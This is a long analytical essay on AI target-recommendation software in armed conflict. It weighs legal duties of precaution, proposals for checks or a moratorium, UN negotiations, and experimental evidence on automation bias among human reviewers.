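In the fourth stage, the software applies the features and a person confirms or rejects each result. A software fault could put the repairer on the list even if he matched none of the proxies, for example by merging his record with another man's. Wolf describes two ways for the operator to catch this. One is a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at some of the data and judges whether the result seems right, since retracing the whole calculation is unrealistic in the time available. The other is to apply a feature that the software has not used, such as whether the man runs a shop. This adds new information, so it is the better precaution if the feature separates fighters from civilians. Officers reportedly checked Lavender's output by confirming that the target was male, which would not have helped the repairer or any other man.

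Even a correct target list can lead to the wrong person. If the system correctly flags a fighter and he then trades in his phone at a repair shop, software that locates him by that phone will show him at the shop after he has left. Requiring a second sign of identity, such as a face on camera, would reduce this risk but also let more real targets escape.

Wolf notes that this last stage has no clear place in established targeting procedures. Soldiers who meet a man face to face usually have to make only one judgement, either that he belongs to the enemy's forces or that he is a particular named person. A system that builds a list from files and then searches for the people on it requires both judgements, and each can be wrong independently. The software has added a step that existing procedure did not have to distinguish before, though defenders of that procedure say it treats every lead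 alike.

### What "feasible" allows

An army could always do more at each stage, but the law does not require everything possible. The states that drafted the Protocol discussed the word "feasible" at length. Lawyers commonly take it to mean "practicable or practically possible", given both humanitarian and military considerations.

Wolf weighs the civilian deaths and injuries that a precaution would prevent against its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to the army's own troops and real targets that get away. If the prevented harm outweighs the disadvantages, the precaution is feasible and the army must take it. This is close to the inequality in the first section, except that *D* now covers all military disadvantages, not only those of delay.

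No state may argue that it is too expensive to avoid deliberately attacking civilians. Wolf adds that even when a precaution costs too much, an attack without it must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. If a system's features produce an extremely high rate of false positives and operators do not correct them, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

The weighing depends on how often the system is wrong, so Wolf's first precaution is to find out its error rate. He imagines an improvement that would halve the errors but take more time and computing. If two in ten of the people flagged are civilians, the improvement removes 100 civilians from every 1,000 names. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it removes five, and the same delay may no longer be worth it. But a low error rate is a weaker excuse for an army that attacks on a large scale. US forces reportedly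 struck 13,000 targets in Iran. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 100, 130 of those would have been wrong, and halving the rate would have spared 65.

In the fruit store case, delay does little harm. A daytime photograph takes one satellite pass and perhaps half a day. Suppose the label has only a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, but 30 people would be inside if it were. Taking the photograph would then save an average of 0.6 lives each time.

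Suppose the missile launcher's crew will fire at a city in ten minutes, and a reviewer wants an hour to rule out that the vehicle is a crane truck. The deaths the missile would cause outweigh a small chance of killing two crane operators, so an hour-long check is not feasible. But taking half a minute to look for a launch tube with a second camera probably is. On Wolf's reading, then, an army still owes some checking in urgent cases, but less than it otherwise would.

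Those two cases are easy because there is little to weigh on one side. Suppose instead that the target is a mid-ranking officer who may leave a house tonight, and that a neighbour could confirm by morning whether a family lives there too. Wolf does not say how to weigh the chance of losing the officer against the chance of bombing the wrong house. He says only that the two need not balance in the way that the proportionality rule requires for civilian harm and military advantage. This leaves commanders who want to attack plenty of room to give great weight to the risk of waiting. The ICRC warned in its 2024 report on challenges to the law of war that some states already weaken the rule on precautions by disputing that they must take all feasible precautions or by treating precautions as a matter of policy.

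A command can also create the delays it complains about. If it sends an analyst more targets than one person can examine properly, every additional minute of checking does hold up other attacks. Wolf's stages partly address this problem. The duty covers the choice of method, so the command has to justify working at that pace with that many people and can't simply point out that the analyst had no time.

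### What a reviewer would need

The ICRC asks developers to build displays that make clear how a system's inputs led to its output, how much weight each dataset carries and how current it is, without overwhelming the user with information. A score of 87 next to the sheds gives an analyst nothing to investigate, but if the display also notes that most of the score comes from a four-year-old entry, the analyst can check whether that entry is still accurate.

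The next step is to consult something outside the system. The ICRC insists on this in war because data can go out of date very quickly once fighting starts, as each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Fighters who hear that frequent phone changes attract attention will stop changing phones, while families who have fled their homes start changing addresses every week. A model trained before the war would then score the fighters lower and the families higher, and its output would look as confident as before. The ICRC also warns that when several systems feed one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process.

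How long a check takes should depend on the target. The ICRC recommends what soldiers call tactical patience, which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. It sets no minimum time, which seems right because a fixed ten minutes would be too long for the launcher and pointless for the sheds, where the analyst needs daylight more than extra time. Wolf lists other conditions for a useful human review, including training, working hours and a system that the operator can understand.

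The analyst must also be able to reject a recommendation. The ICRC asks for systems whose users can challenge an output, and in Wolf's account the operator's main purpose in verification is to reject civilians whom the software has flagged. Neither explains what happens to an analyst whose refusals slow down the target list. If a superior can restore the sheds to the list without new evidence, the analyst's refusal only causes a delay. The ICRC does want armed forces to be able to withdraw the whole system when reviews find problems with its reliability, compliance or safety, until they have modified, retested and re-reviewed it. It goes further than Wolf by ruling out some uses altogether, such as any use of these systems in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

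A written reason for each approval is not among the ICRC's 16 recommendations, but some of them would be hard to carry out without one. For example, the ICRC wants reviews after operations to examine how users responded to a system's outputs, and reviewers can't reconstruct that from a click. For the sheds, one sentence would be enough if it identified the daytime photograph and said what the analyst saw in it. An analyst who couldn't write that sentence would learn before the attack that they lacked this evidence.

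Wolf's analysis also implies that the army should set an acceptable error rate before it sees the list, because a command that sets the limit afterwards can accept more errors whenever it runs short of targets. The army must also specify what the limit measures. The hypothetical model in the first section wrongly flagged only 5 percent of civilian buildings, yet about seven in ten of the buildings it flagged were civilian. It would meet a 5 percent limit on the first figure but not on the second. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in both senses, but his worked examples count errors among the people flagged, which is the figure a reviewer needs.

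Such limits also carry a risk, because an analyst may feel free to stop asking about the individual case once the system has passed its test. The phone repairer is still entitled to the benefit of any doubt about him. This is a good reason to consider the operator, as Dorsey and Bo do, as well as the system, as Wolf does.

The ICRC's position comes close to requiring a separate check on every recommendation, at least where other intelligence is reasonably available. Wolf thinks an operator can reduce errors by checking each name against a new feature, but that whether the law requires this depends on how many errors remain and how burdensome the extra step is. His article supports a duty to consider such a check at every stage. Supporters of an unconditional rule have to argue for it as policy.

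### The speed that the army paid for

The obvious objection is that armies bought this software to go faster. Lyngaas reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven as revolutionary because it replaced a process in which people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Military thinkers describe combat as a contest to observe, orient, decide and act before the enemy does, in which the faster side has an advantage. If every recommendation then waits for a second check, the army has automated only the part of the work that was already quick.

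The first reply is that testing the features, comparing methods and setting the cut-off all happen before the first target appears. These checks might delay the system's entry into service by a week, or about 47 seconds for each of 13,000 targets. None of that delay would occur while a launcher is driving out of a tunnel.

Checks on individual targets take time during the fighting, but an army can recover much of it by adding staff. If each of the roughly 340 targets struck per day in Iran had needed half an hour of a reviewer's time, the checks would have taken 170 hours a day, or 22 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Adding them to the 20-person cell from the Army's exercises with Maven would roughly double the cell, but it would still be only about 2 percent of the size of its predecessor in the Iraq war. The comparison is rough because the cell's size comes from an exercise rather than a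 war, and because a system proposes more targets than an army strikes. Even with five times as many reviewers, though, most of the reduction in staff would remain.

Speed is also worth less than people who raise this objection assume. The ICRC warns that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, for soldiers as well as civilians. If an army looking for trucks bombs a fruit store by mistake, the trucks are still intact and it has used an aircraft that could have gone elsewhere.

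More staff cannot shorten every check. A satellite passes only when its orbit allows, and an army may have only two people who speak the dialect in an intercepted call. A mobile target may be gone before a check that depends on either is finished. Supporters of a separate check have to accept that some of the targets lost this way will have been correctly identified.

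## The view that target recommendations should stop until rules exist

A third group wants armed forces to stop asking software for targets until states have agreed on rules. They would accept a much larger loss than the few targets that escape while a recommendation is being checked.

Guyot and Moyes (2026), writing for Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, call on states to stop using AI-driven systems "as a basis for target recommendations" until rules exist. The rules they want in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* would prevent such systems from ever being the primary basis for a life-and-death decision, let people keep their personal data out of the systems, and require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm follows.

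Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for a UN meeting that June, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It lists conditions for lifting the moratorium. The data must be reliable and lawfully gathered, the pace must not exceed what users can take in, and the systems must be predictable, explainable and traceable. A future system might meet those conditions, but Article 36 would restrict even a very good system.

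### Why its supporters would not settle for more checking

Human Rights Watch argues that the rules on sparing civilians depend on the attacker being able to foresee how a tool will behave in the conditions of its use. Engineers learn this by testing. Mathematical proofs of reliability are hard to apply to systems that work with probabilities, so armies rely on simulations and trials, which cover only some of the situations a war produces. If nobody can explain how the system produces its outputs, it is also hard to say where it might fail in untested situations. On this argument, an army that relies on such a system to attack lacks information the law requires, even if the attack hits no civilians.

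Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, gives an example of a failure that a trial could miss, in which fighters misuse one ambulance and the system begins to treat all ambulances as military. She adds that a published error rate can be misleading, because some systems keep learning from new data and their error rates change as they do.

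Taken strictly, the testing argument would also rule out human analysts, because no army can test them in every situation and they can't always explain a hunch. But an analyst's bad habit affects only that analyst's cases, while a fault in a shared system can affect thousands of targets in a week. That is a good reason to treat software more strictly, though it supports limiting the number of targets as much as it supports a halt.

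The briefing's other main argument is that an army that chooses a faster method can't then say it had no time to check. For example, the British Army tried out a prototype targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 and presented it as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The enemy sets the deadline when a launcher is about to fire, but the deadline for the sheds comes from the analyst's own command, and Human Rights Watch doesn't accept that kind of deadline as an excuse for skipping a check. This is the strongest part of the case, but it hardly requires a halt, since an army could comply by slowing down or hiring reviewers.

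However, checking each target would not limit the total harm. The law weighs civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time, as Hehir (2026) points out in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful. A thousand such strikes in a day would kill 10,000, even if a reviewer had correctly approved each one. Hehir works at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. She asks for binding rules rather than a halt, but wants them before the technology becomes entrenched.

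The best reason to halt target recommendations before negotiating rules is probably that their use could otherwise become entrenched. Guyot and Moyes see a pattern of more attacks with little human evaluation, and they think the diplomatic talks so far risk approving it. Armies that already use the software lose nothing when talks drag on. A halt would give them a reason to want the rules finished, because they would have to go without the software until then.

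### Scores that no observation can contradict

The campaigners argue that nobody can verify some recommendations at all. They also argue that killing people on the basis of their data is wrong even when the data identify the right person. People often confuse these two claims.

The first claim applies to people like the phone repairer, but not to the sheds, because someone with a daytime photograph can find out whether there are army trucks inside tonight. Suppose an analyst doubts the repairer's score. Running the calculation again gives the same number, and the inputs are true, since he does change phones often and one of his customers is a militant. The analyst could have a drone follow him for a week and would see a man who handles phones and meets all sorts of people, but a courier for the armed group might spend the week in much the same way.

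Viveros Álvarez describes how a system may link someone to an enemy commander because the two went to the same school or have an acquaintance in common. The link is real, so checking it only confirms it. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that users apply the law to a picture of the situation that they cannot test.

Testing the system in advance helps less with people than with buildings. Wolf proposed testing each method on people whose status the army already knows, but an army may rely mainly on phone records to decide who belongs to a group without uniforms. Suppose it labels 100 men as members for a test, and 20 of the labels are wrong. The software flags 95 of the 100, and the developer reports that it recognises 95 percent of members. At least 15 of those 95 men are civilians, but the test can't reveal this because it counts the wrong labels as correct.

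How far this claim reaches depends on how the army uses the score. If the score is a clue that a man belongs to the group, there is a fact to check, such as whether he is on its payroll, and a captured document or a neighbour might settle it. An army watching from the air may never get that evidence, but then it has found no support for the recommendation and can drop it. If the army treats the pattern itself as sufficient, no fact could prove the recommendation wrong. But then the army also hasn't established whether the man is a lawful target, which the law requires.

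So a strict rule on separate checks can answer the first claim, because it would allow only the recommendations that some outside fact supports. The rule might stop most recommendations to target people whom software has picked out by their behaviour, and the second and third views would then differ little in practice.

### The argument from dignity

No check answers the second claim. Even if everyone a system flagged really was a fighter, Guyot and Moyes would still object that it treats people "en masse as objects to be processed" and labels a whole society for the purposes of violence. In their view, the law of war depends on moments when a morally engaged human being decides, and a ranked list removes those moments even when every name on it is correct. Viveros Álvarez cites Pope Francis for the same idea, that human dignity depends on proper human control over what AI programs choose.

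More checking can make this wrong worse. To find 500 fighters, the software has to score everyone in the city, including the repairer's children if they own phones. Checking the repairer against a second source makes him safer, but it also means the army collects more information about a man who did nothing, such as by putting a camera on his street or questioning his neighbours.

One difficulty for the argument is that an army may lawfully shell a barracks without knowing anything about the people inside. If killing without regard for the individual violates dignity, so does most lawful killing in war. A defender can reasonably reply that the gunner aims at a military position and does not need to sort civilians first, whereas the scoring system starts by sorting through civilians. But this reply limits the argument to systems that profile people, so the argument would not justify stopping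 software that proposes targets such as radar stations.

It is also unclear whether the people at risk would want dignity in this sense if it made them less safe. A family living next to a fighter might well prefer an accurate machine to a morally engaged officer who bombs the wrong house. Guyot and Moyes answer that the benefits to civilians are imagined, while the harm in real conflicts is actual, which is a factual claim that better evidence could overturn. They don't say that dignity should take priority if the machine would be safer.

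The right to withhold personal data would be open to the fighters as well as the repairer, and the fighters would all use it. The proposal would in effect ban personal data from targeting software, and it would be clearer to argue for it as a ban.

### Whether a halt would save lives

People would still choose targets after a halt, and they too bomb the wrong places, as they did in Kabul in 2021. Hehir acknowledges that even the strike on the school in Minab has mostly been blamed on human error.

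Suppose that staff working without AI strike 100 targets a day and are wrong about 4 percent of them, or four a day. With AI, they strike 400 targets a day and are wrong about 2 percent, or eight a day. A halt would then prevent four wrong strikes a day, even though staff are more accurate with AI. But if the army would eventually strike the same 400 targets without AI, it would make 16 wrong strikes instead of eight. The case for a halt therefore depends partly on whether faster targeting adds targets or only means that the same ones are struck sooner, which may differ from one war to the next.

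### What exactly would stop

A ban also has to distinguish recommending a target from ordinary data analysis. Human Rights Watch says that AI is not a single weapon and that its military uses, which range from predictive maintenance to choosing targets, need different responses. Its moratorium covers only choosing targets, but even there the boundary is unclear. In one morning an analyst might read a machine translation of an intercepted call, search the files for a named man, watch a model draw boxes around trucks, and open a ranked list of possible targets. The list is plainly a recommendation. The translation doesn't propose a target, though an error in it could get someone killed. The Israel Defense Forces say their Lavender system does searches like the one for the named man.

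One possible test for a target recommendation is whether the software puts forward a person or place that nobody had asked about. A ban based on this test would still allow a search for a named man, but it would prohibit ranked lists of targets. It would also prohibit software from drawing boxes around trucks in drone footage, the task for which the Pentagon founded Project Maven. The test is fairly clear, but an army could evade it by having an officer ask about every resident in turn.

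If the ban says only that AI may not be *the* basis for a decision, an army can reply that the analyst's judgement is the basis, as the Pentagon and the IDF already do. Article 36's phrase, "a basis", closes that loophole but might also cover the translation. A narrower halt could allow software to recommend removing targets from a list but not adding them. This would permit automatic comparison with public maps, which might have found the fruit cooperative. Neither organisation proposes this, though it would partly answer the objection that a halt throws away tools that protect civilians.

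### Who would accept it

A halt binds only those who accept it, and outsiders could hardly tell whether a state was complying, since a target list looks the same whether a person or an AI compiled it. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said, according to Hehir, that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If a military can't establish this about its own strikes, a foreign inspector has little chance. The Pentagon's answer is also a strong argument for the traceability that both organisations want, with or without a halt.

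Supporters can rightly say that an army that stops on its own still spares the civilians its software would have mislabelled. But the army would give up an advantage that its enemy kept, and the record of the UN talks suggests that few major military powers would volunteer to do that.

States have discussed military AI at the UN General Assembly since 2024, when the United States voted for a first resolution. In December 2025 the Assembly passed another by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations record. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The US delegation objected that the text could lead towards a system of global governance, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports.

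That resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the UN's first on the subject. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. The United States did not attend, Russia opposed anything binding, and participants broadly agreed only that more talks would be useful.

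On October 30 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a third resolution with 171 states in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). During the committee's debates, Pakistan warned that armies were already using AI to identify targets, while the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain (PressAfrik, *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*). Governments that favour international rules plan to meet next at a summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

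Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further, but a treaty on such weapons might not cover software that only recommends targets. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The next step fell to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before its conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

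Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back during the final night. At about two in the morning, it still included a statement that states would "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the night a setback. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement remained possible. The experts now have two years for their work.

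At the end of 2026, states had agreed to a dialogue on military AI and to two years of work on autonomous weapons, but they had no mandate to negotiate rules for target recommendations. A state that stopped using these recommendations now until rules exist would have to wait a long time, with no end date.

### Facts that would move the argument

Someone who believes that killing people because they fit a profile is wrong in itself will not change their mind because of an error rate. Most of the other disagreements depend on facts that people could find out.

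The defence of existing procedure depends on reviewers noticing wrong recommendations, including late in a shift and after 50 correct ones in a row. If reviewers mostly don't, adding a second person helps only if that person can consult a source that did not feed the software, and it is unclear how often such sources exist in a war. The case for a halt is strongest if they are rare, especially for recommendations to target people whom the software flagged by their behaviour. All three views also depend on how often the software is wrong compared with unaided staff judging similar targets, and on whether commands use the time it saves to examine targets more carefully or to strike more of them.

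## Do human reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Existing procedure is enough only if analysts reject most wrong recommendations. If they don't, the case for a separate check depends on finding a change to the work, such as a different order of steps, that makes reviewers do much better. If no such change exists, the case for a halt grows stronger. Everyone also needs to know how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

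### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Evidence from soldiers is scarce. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. An adviser then offered its own identification, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it. In some rounds, cadets received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was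 right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to settle the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. But these rates appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, when this mistake was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

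Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often, in 44.4 percent of rounds for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice, but the figures probably exaggerate this. The cadets' 516 rounds are about as many as one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, and the advice would have been correct in roughly half of those. The 229 cases that the researchers label algorithm aversion would then be nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. In most of them, the cadets would have already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

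Reviewers can miss many wrong recommendations even when automation bias is low, because they can make the same mistakes as the machine on their own. The cadets were right in 77 percent of their practice rounds. If they did as well in the easier timed rounds, then out of 100 wrong recommendations, 23 would match a mistake the cadet had already made, and about eight more would lead a cadet to abandon a right answer. The cadets would miss about 31 in total, only a quarter of them because of automation bias. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, and by the same calculation would miss about two-thirds of wrong recommendations. The gap in automation bias between the groups remains after controlling for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill doesn't seem to explain all of it.

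Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was no guide to accuracy. If an army tells analysts that its software has passed rigorous trials, they may well question its advice less, even when the advice is wrong.

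The cadets treated advice much the same whether it came from an AI or a human analyst. This fits the view that a machine's lead is like any other lead. It also suggests a risk in adding a second human reviewer, who may defer to a colleague's verdict as readily as to an AI's if they hear it first.

These results are hard to apply to a targeting cell. Cadets are not targeting officers, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the researchers can't say whether West Point's training caused the difference between cadets and the public. Ten seconds is closer to the 20 seconds reported for some reviews in Gaza than to the days that staff could spend on the sheds, and nobody can order a photograph in that time. A person's membership of an armed group also can't be seen the way an aircraft's shape can. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one feature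 was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice from the picture. An analyst looking at the phone repairer's score is in much the same position as a cadet in those rounds.

The public sample came from a larger experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the test to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

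Switching answers can correct a mistake as well as create one, so the curve measures reliance on the machine, not errors. Few people were near its upper end, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly. The participants also received no training, so the results don't prove that a short introductory course would make analysts more trusting. An army that plans to rely on such a course has good reason to test its effect on trust first.

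### When nobody can look again

Most people in the aircraft tests kept their first answer, but Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got a very different result in two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial photographs one after another, each for about two-thirds of a second, with a symbol marking the site as enemy or civilian. One photograph then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had described itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

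When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time, and the 423 online participants in the second did so 67.3 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 percent in their first answers to 53.8 percent after a disagreement. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. People still reversed their answers in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

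When the robot agreed with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random and so gave them no evidence. Similarly, an analyst who half suspects that the sheds are a depot could see the label "depot", feel surer and write a firmer note, which the next person would then read as a separate judgement.

Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so they seem to have been more resistant to advice to kill than to advice to spare. This tendency would help a system that could only propose removing targets from a list.

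Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. No army would buy a system that gives random advice, and the participants were students and online volunteers who had only a fading memory to rely on. The two sets of percentages also measure different things, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. If the cadets' practice scores carried over to the timed rounds, the cadets gave up a right answer in roughly one disagreement in ten. One obvious difference between the tests, among several, is that the cadets saw the features they needed, while the drone participants could not look for the symbol again. If that explains much of the gap, an analyst with a daytime photograph of the sheds should be far better at resisting a wrong label than one who has only a score.

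### Radiologists with wrong advice

Years of practice might help a reviewer catch wrong recommendations more than a few minutes of instruction would. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

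| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists in the other cases, so the fall from about 80 percent does not measure only the harm from wrong advice.

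The hypothetical model in the first section flagged 19 depots and 49 civilian buildings, so 72 percent of its list was civilian. If reviewers accepted and rejected its labels at the rates of the very experienced radiologists, they would keep 16 depots and 27 civilian buildings, and the civilian share would fall to 63 percent. At the rates of the inexperienced group, they would keep 15 depots and 39 civilian buildings. The civilian share would still be 72 percent, so their review would shorten the list without making it more accurate. Rating a mammogram on a scale is a different task from accepting a target, but the calculation shows why an army needs to know how often its reviewers accept right recommendations as well as wrong ones.

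The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying this study's figures to clinical practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. Reviewers did somewhat better in a study closer to practice, cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine. Clinicians in that study accepted a machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent ended in unnecessary drug treatment.

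Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram test were wrong. An army would presumably demand a more accurate system, but greater accuracy can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has just approved 50 correct recommendations may therefore be less likely to catch the next wrong one than these experiments imply.

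One reason is that people look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of people reading mammograms. When the AI wrongly reported no cancer, readers spent less time looking at the cancers, and the median share they detected fell from 71 to 39 percent. The aircraft test could not measure this kind of error, in which a person overlooks something because the machine didn't flag it. In targeting, it could happen when software reports no civilians near a building and the analyst doesn't search the image for any.

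Radiologists can also learn from biopsies and later scans whether they were right, while an analyst may never find out what was in a building that was struck. Analysts may therefore develop less of the skill that helped the very experienced radiologists, even after years in a targeting cell.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Air-defence crews can reject a correct identification as well as accept a wrong one. In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own wrong judgement.

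It may be unfair to blame only the crew. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Vincennes as a case study of how flaws in acquiring systems and developing software contribute to military accidents. Correct data are of little use if the people who need them cannot easily find or understand them. To the extent that this was the problem, a better display might have helped more than telling the crew to trust the computer.

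In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died, as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports. Another Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar. The two shootdowns amounted to 18 percent of Patriot engagements, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

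The Patriot crews had trusted wrong data. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the system's tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft had both failed. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, quoted by MIT Technology Review, found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software". The board added that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but US batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills in monitoring other air traffic had atrophied because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

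This was partly a matter of policy. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers and not with the operator's psychology. A test of individual cadets would miss faults in procedure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It similarly argues that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into the way people use a system.

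John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that with an inadequately trained crew, an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system". Breaking Defense (2017), which quotes him, also reports that a battery shot down the F-18 after the Army had introduced new measures to put people firmly in control. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the Army researchers who investigated recommended re-examining both the whole approach to automation, to give operators effective control, and the level of expertise crews needed.

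Operators cannot detect some faults without another source of information. Ding describes an accident in which a Patriot computer had run so long without a restart that it no longer tracked incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but had not prioritized it because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer on that long. A crew relying only on the display could not have known that it was wrong.

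Neither overruling the machine when in doubt nor deferring to it would have saved both the airliner and the Tornado. Air-defence crews have to decide very quickly, but staff working on the sheds have time to check whether the person or the machine is correct, if their procedures prompt them to.

### Changing the reviewer's task

A common proposal is for analysts to record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments all did this, and many still deferred to the machine, so judging first is not enough. But because none of them saw the machine's answer first, the results don't show how much judging first helped. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the recommendation appears, or showing it only on request. They cite research by Buçinca and others in which measures that made people think more analytically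 reduced overtrust. That research concerned planning healthy meals, and Holbrook and colleagues say only that such measures might work for decisions to kill.

Judging first does create a useful record of when the analyst changed their mind. An army could then require new evidence for some changes. For example, an analyst who first marked the sheds "civilian" or "cannot tell" could change this to "depot" only by citing a source that was not on the screen before. None of these experiments included such a rule. The rule targets the cases in which Holbrook's participants did worst, where they abandoned a right answer only because a machine had disagreed.

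Having analysts judge a building before they know the software's answer is harder in practice than in an experiment. If they see only buildings that the software has nominated, they already know its answer. They would need unmarked images that include some buildings it did not nominate, which adds work. Long use of the software can also influence what analysts think before they see its answer. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped receiving its advice.

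Another proposal is for the command to plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Dratsch and colleagues in effect did this with their 12 wrong suggestions, and it worked well as a measurement, but they did not test whether it makes reviewers more careful afterwards. There is some reason to hope that it would, because people have been found to check less when a system is nearly always right, and planted errors would regularly give them something to find.

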